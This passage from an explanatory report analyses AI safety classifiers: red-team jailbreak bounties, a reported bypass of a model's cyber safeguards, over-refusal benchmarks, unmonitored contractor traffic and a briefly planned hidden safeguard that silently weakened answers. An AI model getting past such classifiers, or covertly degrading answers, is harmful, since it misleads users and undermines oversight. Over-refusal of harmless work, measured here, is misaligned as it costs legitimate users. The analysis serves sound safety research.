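Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack each design. They counted a high-risk vulnerability when an attack got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

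| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack attempts | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Traffic refused | Cost of computation (first generation = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Cascade with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

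The last row reflects more than 1,700 hours of attacks, which produced no universal jailbreak. The 0.05% comes from a month-long shadow deployment, in which the system evaluated live traffic but its verdicts had no effect. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, reports that the final system adds about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

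### Did both errors fall?

Both measured errors were lower with Anthropic's exchange classifier than with its first-generation design. Attackers found fewer than half as many vulnerabilities per attempt, and the system refused about half as much traffic. The exchange classifier required more computation, but later designs eliminated the increase.

The size of the improvement is less certain. Anthropic's summary describes the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries. But the 0.38% is the increase in refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, while the 0.05% is the share of all queries that the new system flagged, including any that were harmful. Cunningham and colleagues also measured the rebuilt first-generation system on production traffic, where it refused 0.073% of queries. The final system refused about a third less than that, but slightly more than the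 two designs in between.

The evidence on leakage also rests on small numbers. At the first generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The three newer designs together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, which is stronger evidence than any single design provides that the new approach leaks less. But the tests are not fully comparable, because the classifiers guarded different Claude models, and for the last two designs Anthropic replaced half the questions and changed the rewards. Experts working outside the reward program also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort.

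Holding one error fixed is a fairer way to check whether the trade-off curve has moved. Cunningham and colleagues did this on a stored set of about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers. They set each classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat and compared how many attacks got through. A probe and a classifier combined let through fewer attacks than either did alone. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers caught more attacks at a fixed false positive rate, and wrongly flagged fewer chemistry questions when the share of attacks caught was held constant.

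Both errors can therefore fall when the method improves. The provider still has to choose a threshold on the new curve, and can use the improvement to reduce refusals, leakage or both. The 0.05% figure is the result of one such choice for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It doesn't apply to Fable 5, whose classifiers have a deliberate safety margin.

### Comparing models from the outside

Outsiders can't usually change a provider's thresholds, so they compare different models on the same prompts. Röttger and colleagues built *XSTest* (2023), one of two common test sets for lost legitimate use, from 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. They attributed many false refusals to lexical overfitting, in which a model reacts to alarming words instead of the meaning of the request.

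Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) say in *OR-Bench* that XSTest is small and had become too easy for the best models by 2024. To build a larger test automatically, they had a language model write harmful prompts and rewrite them as harmless ones, then had three other models vote on whether each result was safe. The test has 80,000 prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that at least three leading models had refused.

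OR-Bench's hard subset exaggerates refusal rates because Cui and colleagues chose prompts that models had refused. Some harmful prompts also pass the vote. Cui and colleagues estimate that if 10% of the rewritten prompts were still harmful, about 1.8% of the accepted ones would be. They also acknowledge that a simple count of refusals misses partial answers. Neither test resembles a provider's real traffic, so a refusal rate of 10% on OR-Bench doesn't mean that a model refuses 10% of its users' requests. Developers can also tune their systems to such tests. Sharma and colleagues used OR-Bench to set their thresholds, so a low refusal rate on it would be weak evidence that their system rarely refuses legitimate requests.

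*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured both errors in 21 open-weight models, using both tests and two others. It found almost no correlation between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it gave harmful answers to toxic ones (r = −0.032, p = 0.89). On OR-Bench, Qwen-2.5-7B had low rates of both errors, 0.80% and 0.16%. Airavata, a small Indian model, refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and gave harmful answers to 11.7% of toxic ones.

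Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that the two errors are effectively independent. This is good evidence that a high refusal rate doesn't make a model safe, but it doesn't show that a developer can reduce refusals in a given model without increasing leakage, because each model has its own trade-off curve and the audit recorded only one point on each.

An invented example shows how the trade-off can disappear. Suppose that developers of a weak model and a strong one can each choose between two settings:

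| | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model, loose | 2% | 12% |
| Weak model, strict | 8% | 6% |
| Strong model, loose | 1% | 4% |
| Strong model, strict | 4% | 1% |

Each developer faces a trade-off between the two errors. But if the first developer picks the strict setting and the second picks the loose one, an auditor sees error rates of 8% and 6% for the first model and 1% and 4% for the second, so the model that refuses more also leaks more. Across enough models of different quality, the correlation between the two errors could be positive, negative or close to zero.

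The audit's result also depends heavily on one model, Airavata. Without it, the published OR-Bench figures give a correlation of about −0.38, the direction expected from a trade-off, though with so few models this could be chance. Harmful answers were also difficult to measure. Two AI judges agreed almost perfectly on over-refusal rates (r = 0.990) but much less on harmful-answer rates (r = 0.356). For one Llama model, one judge put the harmful-answer rate at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. Random error in measuring either over-refusal or harmful answers pulls the correlation between them toward zero.

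Cui and colleagues had compared 32 models and found that those that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Their study used different models from Al Hasan and Biswas's, and it used the hard subset of harmless prompts. It also counted refusals of toxic prompts, while Al Hasan and Biswas counted harmful answers, so responding to a toxic prompt with a harmless correction counted against a model in Cui's study but not in Al Hasan and Biswas's.

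Experiments that change one model at a time are better evidence of a trade-off. Cui and colleagues added an instruction to be safe as well as helpful to four models, and all four refused both toxic and harmless prompts more often. GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal rate rose by about 35 percentage points on toxic prompts and about 55 on harmless ones. Mistral Large had a much better trade-off, with increases of about 20 and 10 points. Zhang and colleagues' experiment with blank images, described earlier, also raised refusals and lowered harmful answers within the same models.

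### What published rates leave out

A rate per request is hard to convert into a rate per user. If wrong blocks fell at random on 0.05% of requests, about 26% of people who sent 600 requests a month would get at least one. If the blocks cluster on a few topics, far fewer people are affected, but those people are blocked repeatedly. An AI agent can make hundreds of requests during a long task, and one wrong block may interrupt the whole task. Account figures don't solve this problem either. Anthropic reports on its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, but those bans cover all kinds of violations and can't be compared with a share of blocked requests.

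Averages can also hide losses among specialists. The 2025 classifiers added 0.38 percentage points to the overall refusal rate, but 3.4 points on a sample of users' chemistry questions, of which Claude already refused 3.6% without them. If chemistry made up 1% of traffic, wrongly blocking 3.4% of it would add only 0.034 points to the overall rate. The classifiers also wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general exam for language models, and 26% of those in GPQA, which are much harder. For the 2026 system, Cunningham and colleagues mention that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, but give no figure.

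Al Hasan and Biswas found that refusals can also be concentrated on prompts about a particular group. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts in a test about demographic groups, but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. In one case, a related Llama model refused to answer a person who said they were proud of being Jewish.

Misuse that the classifier misses doesn't appear in its logs as misuse. The provider could have people review a random sample of unflagged requests, but this works badly when misuse is rare. In the earlier example, with 5 missed attacks among 100 million requests, reviewers would have to read about 20 million requests to find one. They would find more by concentrating on suspicious accounts, but they couldn't use the result to estimate how much misuse is missed across all traffic.

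Providers rely on paid attacks on their own systems, and the results are easy to misread. A rate of 0.005 vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts means that attackers discovered a new method once in 200,000 attempts, not that one harmful request in 200,000 gets an answer. Someone who finds or buys a universal jailbreak can use it repeatedly until the provider notices.

### Traffic that no classifier checks

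Every rate so far describes traffic that passes through the safeguard. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a large amount of traffic had not passed through it. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on the company's human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges.

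A setting meant only for internal use had switched off blocking and logging, so nobody could review the exchanges without the raw transcripts. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors. Anthropic acknowledged that many of those vendors couldn't have screened out even relatively unsophisticated attackers, and thought a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of them.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the period, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the others came from exercises in which people tried to elicit harmful answers. The checking model can also make both kinds of error, so the 62 are neither a count of confirmed misuse nor an upper limit on it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security researcher's commentary on ai.rud.is, reports that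 Anthropic also revised its February assessment of chemical and biological risk, though the new rating was still no higher than "low".

A gap like this can matter more than the choice of threshold. If a share u of all misuse goes through unchecked channels and the classifier has recall r on the rest, its recall over all misuse is

r·(1 − u).

Suppose r is 95% and u is 10%. The system then catches 85.5% of misuse. A stricter threshold that raised r to 99% would increase this only to 89.1%, and it would block more harmless requests from the public. Running the original classifier on every channel would increase it to 95% without blocking more requests from ordinary users, although contractors hired to test harmful requests would need an exemption with some other form of oversight.

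### When nobody can tell who was harmless

Measuring error rates also requires someone to establish which requests were harmful, which may be impossible for dual-use research even after an investigation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that five of these cases could have supported the development of biological weapons. In two of the five, researchers had sought Claude's help with gain-of-function research, which enhances pathogens to study how they might cause a pandemic.

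Anthropic acknowledged that such work can be beneficial or harmful and that its purpose is hard to determine, especially when sophisticated actors hide their motives. It treated the cases as evidence that state actors of concern were doing dual-use research and evading its access controls, but not as evidence that Claude was bringing a biological attack closer. Cutting the researchers off was a collateral loss if their purpose was legitimate, and any help Claude gave them beforehand was leakage if it wasn't. Anthropic selected the most notable cases, so we can't infer from them how common either outcome is.

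Unresolved cases can leave a wide range of possible error rates. Suppose investigators review 1,000 blocked requests and find that 100 were clearly misuse, 500 were clearly harmless and 400 could have been either. The classifier's precision is then between 10% and 50%. If the investigators drop the 400 unclear requests, they get about 17%, which looks exact but assumes the unclear requests were harmful as often as the clear ones. Publishing the full range would be more accurate. To narrow it, a provider needs information beyond the text of the requests. Anthropic concluded that safeguarding this kind of content requires signals about users' accounts and institutions, and enough retained data to identify misuse afterward.

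## How did Anthropic set, tighten and loosen the classifiers on Claude Fable 5?

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 with classifiers that it knew would block many harmless requests, and it changed them several times over the next five months. Claude Mythos 5, which it released to a small group of vetted organizations, is the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted, so any difference in what the two can do comes from the safeguards.

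### The launch settings

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes classifiers for three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's outputs to train a competing one). When a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic considered this a far better experience than a refusal. However, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models explains that developers using the API got no automatic fallback. Unless they had set one up, a flagged request failed, so false positives were worse for them than for people using the Claude app.

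Anthropic made the biology classifier the broadest. On earlier models, Anthropic had blocked only a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons. It was no longer sure this was enough, because well-resourced attackers might want help with risky research and the models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos 5 predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. It beat specialized protein models, although Anthropic hadn't trained it for the task. The skill is useful for gene therapy, but someone could also use it to design a dangerous virus.

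The system card describes an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, designed defenses against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist outperformed all three teams that had one. This is consistent with the model making up for missing expertise, but six teams are too few to prove much, and none worked without the model. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross its threshold for replacing the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons, but said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models.

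The announcement said that most biology and chemistry requests would go to Opus 4.8. In August, Anthropic said it had intentionally launched with "almost all biology queries blocked". A very broad classifier let people use Fable 5 for everything else while researchers worked on a better one. Waiting for that one would have delayed the launch by weeks or months.

This argument depends on comparing the blocks with a delayed launch. On that comparison, biologists lost nothing, since they could already use Opus 4.8, and everyone else got Fable 5 sooner. If the blocks are compared with a perfect classifier instead, every harmless biology question that went to Opus 4.8 was a loss. The comparison with a delayed launch is fair only while the broad setting is temporary. It also leaves out the option of launching on the same day with a somewhat narrower classifier and accepting more leakage.

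For cybersecurity, Anthropic made the safety margin much larger than in any earlier launch. In the month before release, it doubled the number of people working on these safeguards by moving staff from other teams. The early evidence on leakage was good but incomplete. Outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, made progress toward one in a brief test. An external partner sent single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. Anthropic also reported that Fable 5 made no progress on a set of offensive hacking tasks, but nobody in that test tried to evade the safeguards, so it measured only how well the classifiers caught undisguised requests.

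### How often the classifiers intervened

According to the launch announcement, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The announcement doesn't contain the much lower figure that people also quote for Fable 5, 0.05% of queries. That figure matches the share of traffic that Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ flagged on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, where they guarded against a narrower set of dangers.

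The two figures also use different units, sessions and requests. If each request had an independent 0.05% chance of a flag, about 1% of sessions with 20 requests would contain one, and about 5% of sessions with 100 requests would. Converting a rate per session into a rate per request requires knowing how long sessions are and how much the flags cluster.

Neither figure is a false positive rate or shows how the flags were spread across topics. For example, if 2% of sessions involved biology and almost all of those sessions triggered a fallback, the overall rate could still be below 5%.

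A single false positive can also affect later answers. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the conversation stays on the less capable model until the user switches back. The classifier may then fire again, because the original request is still in the conversation. The classifiers also check files, search results and anything else the model reads, so they can fire on text the user never typed.

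### Hidden safeguards against AI development work

Fable 5 launched with a fourth kind of safeguard, aimed at people using it to build advanced language models. It covered tasks such as designing AI chips and building the systems that train very large models. Anthropic worried that Claude could speed up other developers who might protect their own models less well, although it said it was uncertain how severe this risk was.

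Unlike the other three, this safeguard was invisible. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the original system card, in which Anthropic said it would limit the model's effectiveness by methods such as changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activity, or adjusting a small share of its parameters. The user would still get an answer from Fable 5, but a less useful one. Anthropic estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

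The day after the launch, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) drew attention to the passage. Anthropic quickly reversed the decision, and by June 11 it had changed the system card to say that these requests, too, would fall back to an Opus model. In a statement that Willison reproduces, Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. It said an invisible one can have a narrower target, which had let it launch quickly "with very few false positives". It now called this "the wrong tradeoff". A spokesperson apologized in Fortune (2026) and warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers.

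When users can see that a safeguard has flagged a request, attackers can reword the request and retry until it is no longer flagged. To keep leakage constant, the developer then has to block a wider range of similar requests. A hidden safeguard gives attackers less to learn from, so it can be narrower.

But hiding the safeguard makes each false positive worse. An honest engineer who sees a notice can rephrase the request, use another tool or complain, while one who gets a deliberately weakened answer may spend days on it without knowing why it fails. If a visible fallback harms an honest user a tenth as much as a refusal, and a hidden failure does twice as much harm as a refusal, then hidden errors on 0.03% of requests would do as much damage as visible errors on 0.6%. The developer also loses complaints that would help it find mistakes, and outsiders can't check whether the 0.03% figure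 is accurate.

Some critics objected to the category itself. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that the border between developing frontier language models and other AI research, including much safety research, is extremely blurry, and that Anthropic's classifiers have tended to fire too often. Willison thought Anthropic should drop this kind of refusal entirely, but Anthropic kept it and made it visible. The 0.03% estimate described the hidden version, so it can't be used for the visible one.

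### The export controls and a stricter classifier

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, the company suspended both models for everyone. eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide* reports that the order cited national security without giving details.

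Anthropic traced it to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that the same help was available elsewhere. It tested less capable models and found that many, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration.

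Anthropic believed the bypass had reached only into the safety margin. The company says one purpose of the margin is to contain such bypasses. A jailbreak often unlocks a narrow behavior close to the boundary, and if that behavior is harmless, the attacker has gained little. Attackers would need a stronger technique to reach dangerous behavior.

Even so, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier for the reported behavior. It blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, had tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

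The 99% figure is recall for one known technique, on which Anthropic had specifically trained the classifier. It is weak evidence of how the classifier would handle an attacker who used a different one.

If Anthropic's account is right, the change is also hard to justify by the harm it prevented. Attackers could get the same help from other models, so blocking it on Fable 5 barely reduced what they could do, while programmers got more false positives. The stronger justification is that the change accompanied the return of the service, after a suspension that had blocked every legitimate use. Anthropic doesn't say whether the government required the classifier before lifting the controls, but if it did, a somewhat worse error rate was a much smaller loss than a continued suspension.

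The episode also sets an awkward precedent for safety margins. A margin is useful because a developer can tolerate small intrusions into it. If every reported intrusion makes the developer block more requests, the margin will keep growing even when nobody has reached anything dangerous.

### What security researchers objected to

Three days into the suspension, about 100 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter calling on the US government to reverse it. Stan (2026), in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*, reports their argument that the ban deprived defenders of the model while GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, took its place. The letter was about the government's ban, not Anthropic's settings, but its reasoning applies to any broad block on cyber work. If attackers can switch to another model, the block mainly affects people who follow the rules.

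Other security researchers objected to the classifiers. The French news report *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité* describes their complaints that simple tasks such as analyzing code set off the filters, which they believed were reacting to keywords. Some considered the filters reason enough not to use the model. When Fable 5 returned, CyberScoop expected the new restrictions to make defensive work even harder. It also quoted Christopher Padilla, a former US export control official, who welcomed the end of the controls but criticized the "ad hoc, transactional policymaking" behind them. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) described the result as a fragile truce between the company and the administration.

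Some outside evidence suggests that the stricter classifier affected ordinary work. AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks* reports that Fable 5 scored about 10 points lower than in June on a benchmark called Apex Sway, with the largest drop on tasks that involve monitoring software systems. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that users thought the model itself had become worse until an outside tester showed that it was the same model and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. One benchmark can't establish how much typical users lost, but the drop is consistent with Anthropic's own admission.

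Anthropic said it had expected people to be frustrated when its classifiers blocked harmless work, and had accepted these false positives so that it could make the model's other abilities widely available. It promised to reduce them and invited researchers to report jailbreaks through a new program on HackerOne, a site where companies collect reports of security flaws.

### Four categories of cyber request

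After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published a list of what the cyber classifiers should and shouldn't block. It sorts requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorized attacks that test a system's defenses), writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
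| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that existing tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as part of the safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, with some false positives |

Some prohibited requests have legitimate purposes. Security teams regularly practice evading detection software and moving data out of a network to test whether their defenses detect it. Anthropic blocks these requests anyway because it thinks answering them would help attackers far more than defenders and could do great harm. Under the expected-cost rule, it judges L to be so much larger than C that it doesn't need to estimate who is asking.

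Legitimate use is much more common in the high-risk category. Security professionals do these tasks routinely, so blocking all of them also blocks a large amount of legitimate work. Anthropic presents the block as a temporary setting that it could relax with better access controls.

Anthropic treats the search for vulnerabilities differently from most other dual-use work. It tries to block only the discovery of flaws that other widely available models can't find, along with the automatic writing of exploits. It doesn't want to block the search in general, since finding and responsibly reporting flaws helps defenders more than attackers. This policy follows from counting only uplift, but it is difficult for a classifier to apply. A programmer who asks for a code review doesn't know in advance how obscure the flaws will be. The classifier can examine the answer as well as the question, but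 it then has to judge whether another model would have found the same flaw. This difficulty may be one reason so much low-risk work falls inside the margin.

The categories can also be hard to tell apart. Studying how a piece of malware works is benign, while debugging it is prohibited, even though both requests may contain the same code and much of the same vocabulary.

### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

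The dispute over the Amazon report was partly about how serious it was, and no common standard existed for deciding. Anthropic has therefore drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. It adds up scores for four things:

- Capability gain is how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
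- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn of it.

If a jailbreak's capability gain is zero, scoring stops and it is rated level 0, however easy or well known it is. Capability gain is lower when only some of the model's outputs work and an expert has to pick them out, because the attacker then has to supply part of the skill.

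Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that was disclosed in December 2021. If someone had used a jailbroken model to discover the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. If someone did the same today, the gain would be zero, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the bypass added almost no capability, so it would probably be rated level 0. That rating depends heavily on the comparison with other tools. A developer whose model has been bypassed has an interest in finding that other tools could do as much, and a government that doubts the finding needs a way to repeat the tests. The scale also has the same problem as discounting harm because rivals are careless. Each time a company releases a capable model with weak protection, the same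 leak from every other model is rated less severe.

Because the scale adds its scores, a public, easy technique that gives a small capability gain can get the same total as a secret, difficult one that gives a much larger gain. Anthropic lets reviewers raise the level but not lower it. They can raise it when the formula underestimates the danger, for instance if a narrow technique reveals one critical flaw in widely used software, or if no quick fix exists.

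All four scores measure what an attacker gains, not how many harmless requests a fix would block. The scale can therefore help a developer decide how urgently to respond, but not how strict to make the new classifier.

### The August biology update

On August 7, Anthropic loosened the biology classifier. In its tests, the update cut biology-related fallbacks across its products by about 85%. Anthropic intended the update to help most with everyday health and education questions, such as interpreting lab results, and to give doctors and nurses more support with clinical work.

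To make the change, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in much more detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data. Fable 5 still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research or drug development.

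The announcement contains much less about leakage. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. It gives no miss rate and no results from people trying to get past the new version.

The 85% drop in fallbacks doesn't show how many dangerous requests the new classifier misses. Suppose the old classifier flagged 100,000 harmless biology requests and 100 dangerous ones a day, and the new one flags 15,000 harmless requests. If it still catches all 100 dangerous requests, fallbacks fall by 84.9%. If it catches only 50, they fall by 85.0%.

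Anthropic retrained the classifier on better data and says the new version distinguishes harmless from dual-use questions more finely, which suggests that the trade-off curve improved. But the diagram accompanying its explanation also shows the boundary moving so that the classifier allows more. Either change would reduce fallbacks, and only measurements of leakage before and after could distinguish their effects. More detailed exemptions also give attackers more to imitate, and Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research.

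Anthropic's announcement defines false positives as cases in which a classifier fires on content outside its intended scope. Professional virology is inside that scope, so flagging a vaccine researcher's legitimate question does not count as a false positive, even though the researcher loses a harmless use. This may help explain why Anthropic could say in September that biology was among the categories with its lowest false positive rates, while still advising professional biologists not to rely on Fable 5.

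According to the same help page, Anthropic charges for requests that its biology, distillation or AI development classifiers block before the model has written anything. It doesn't charge for cyber requests blocked at that stage. The company says charging disrupts coordinated attacks on its safeguards because attackers have to pay for failed attempts. Honest users also pay when a classifier blocks them by mistake, which is presumably why the low false positive rate matters.

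### Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2

Anthropic set looser safeguards on Opus 5 than on Fable 5, which is more capable. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that people can use Opus 5 to scan source code for vulnerabilities and to sort through security problems. Requests to write exploits, carry out penetration tests or look for flaws in compiled programs may still go to Opus 4.8. An attacker is more likely than a program's owner to have only the compiled version, which is the form that computers run.

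Opus 5 has no fallback for biology. Anthropic says the model is not as good as Fable 5 at the long research projects that could lead to novel dangers, so it uses safeguards similar to those on Opus 4.8. When Anthropic later released the more capable Opus 5.5, it added biology classifiers like Fable 5's, as well as classifiers for AI development work. Users who moved from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 therefore got a better model but had more of their virology questions sent to a fallback model. This is consistent with setting thresholds according to how much a model would add to someone's ability to cause harm.

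Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic again released it in two forms and put additional safeguards on the general version, in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. On its help page for the Fable models, Anthropic says Fable 5.1 can assist with routine cybersecurity tasks but tells users to expect high fallback rates.

Anthropic also published a rare direct measurement of how much its safeguards reduce performance on legitimate tasks. As paddo points out, the company listed Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in the same table of benchmark results. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, which tests how well AI agents complete tasks on a computer's command line. Anthropic attributed the gap to its cyber safeguards, even though the tasks weren't about cybersecurity. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share the same weights, so comparing them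 isolates the effect of the safeguards much better than comparing models with different weights would.

The classifiers may have flagged more than 5.1% of tasks to produce a 5.1-point loss, because the fallback model can still complete some flagged tasks. For example, if Mythos 5.1 could solve 90% of the flagged tasks and the fallback could solve 60%, the classifiers would have had to flag about 17% of all tasks. The score measures how much worse the finished work was, which may matter more to users than the number of flags.

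The fallback affects leakage too. Paddo reports that in Anthropic's attack tests on the 5.1 models, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. A fallback limits the damage only if the weaker model can safely answer the requests it receives. A classifier has marked those requests as suspicious, so they're likely to include a far higher share of attacks than ordinary traffic.

Anthropic kept the same arrangement in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026). Fable is available to everyone, with strong cyber and biology safeguards, and Mythos is available to organizations that apply and pass a check. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) notes that Anthropic again judged the model to be below its threshold for novel biological weapons, and agrees with that decision.

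According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and Anthropic says that its safeguards are as strong as the previous model's. Together, these statements amount to a claim that the trade-off curve has improved. The August announcement gave a figure for fallbacks but said only that the classifier still generally worked. The early tests support the claim that Fable 5.2 blocks fewer requests, but showing that its safeguards are as strong would require running the same attacks on both versions, with enough attempts to detect a difference, and fresh attacks by people who know what the new classifier allows.

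## What have OpenAI, Google and other hosted providers disclosed about their settings?

OpenAI has repeatedly launched models with safeguards it expected to interrupt legitimate work. Like Anthropic, it says it prefers to start with strict safeguards and loosen them later. It has published error rates for parts of these safeguards since 2025, when it first treated a model as if it might be able to help a novice create a biological weapon.

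### ChatGPT agent and the case for acting early

ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, could browse the web and run code on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) divides risky biological content into three categories:

- Weaponization is help that is unlikely to have a legitimate use, such as getting around the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders.
- High-risk dual use is practical help with designing, modifying or growing a self-replicating biological agent, even for vaccine research.
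- Low-risk dual use is general scientific explanation.

OpenAI trained the model to refuse weaponization requests and to avoid detailed, practical help on dual-use topics. A two-stage monitor also checked every user message, tool call and final answer. First, a fast classifier flagged content about biology. A reasoning model then categorized the flagged content and determined whether the user could safely see it.

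| Stage | What it had to detect | Recall | Precision | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Biology | 96.0% | 73.7% | A sample resembling ordinary traffic |
| Reasoning monitor | Weaponization and high-risk dual use | 83.8% | 64.7% | Borderline cases and jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed |

OpenAI set the topic classifier's threshold by requiring a recall of at least 95%, so the classifier could miss at most 5% of the content it was meant to flag. OpenAI said it had put safety first by favoring high recall over precision, and that the safeguards would sometimes block safe uses.

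These figures are a limited guide to users' experience. As in Anthropic's cascade, false alarms at the first stage did not block anyone. The recall of the whole system can't be found by multiplying the two recall figures, which gives about 80%, because the two tests used different data. The reasoning monitor's false positive rate also depends on the share of harmful examples in its test set, which OpenAI did not give. If half the examples were harmful, the monitor flagged about 46% of the harmless ones. That rate would be alarming in ordinary use, but OpenAI had chosen the examples because they were difficult.

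Sixteen specialists with biosafety-relevant PhDs also tried to get dangerous answers from the product. They sent OpenAI 179 reports, 16 of which exceeded its internal thresholds for biological risk. Another 25 described needless refusals of safe questions. The counts don't show how often either error occurs, but the exercise found both, even though OpenAI had asked the testers to look only for dangerous answers.

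OpenAI applied the safeguards as a precaution. It said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is the threshold for "High" biological capability in its policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework.

Decision theory supports blocking requests before a model's dangerous capability is proven, but less strictly than if it were proven. Suppose that answering a misuse request would be 10,000 times as bad as a wrong block if the model had the capability, and harmless otherwise. A developer that thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has it should set L to 1,000, which raises the blocking threshold from about a 0.01% probability of misuse to a still strict 0.1%. Further testing is valuable here because a clear result either way would change the best setting.

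### Safe-completions

With GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI began training models to respond to risky requests with the most helpful answer its safety policy allows, rather than teaching them when to refuse. In this approach, which it calls safe-completions, OpenAI judges the model's answer instead of guessing at the user's intent.

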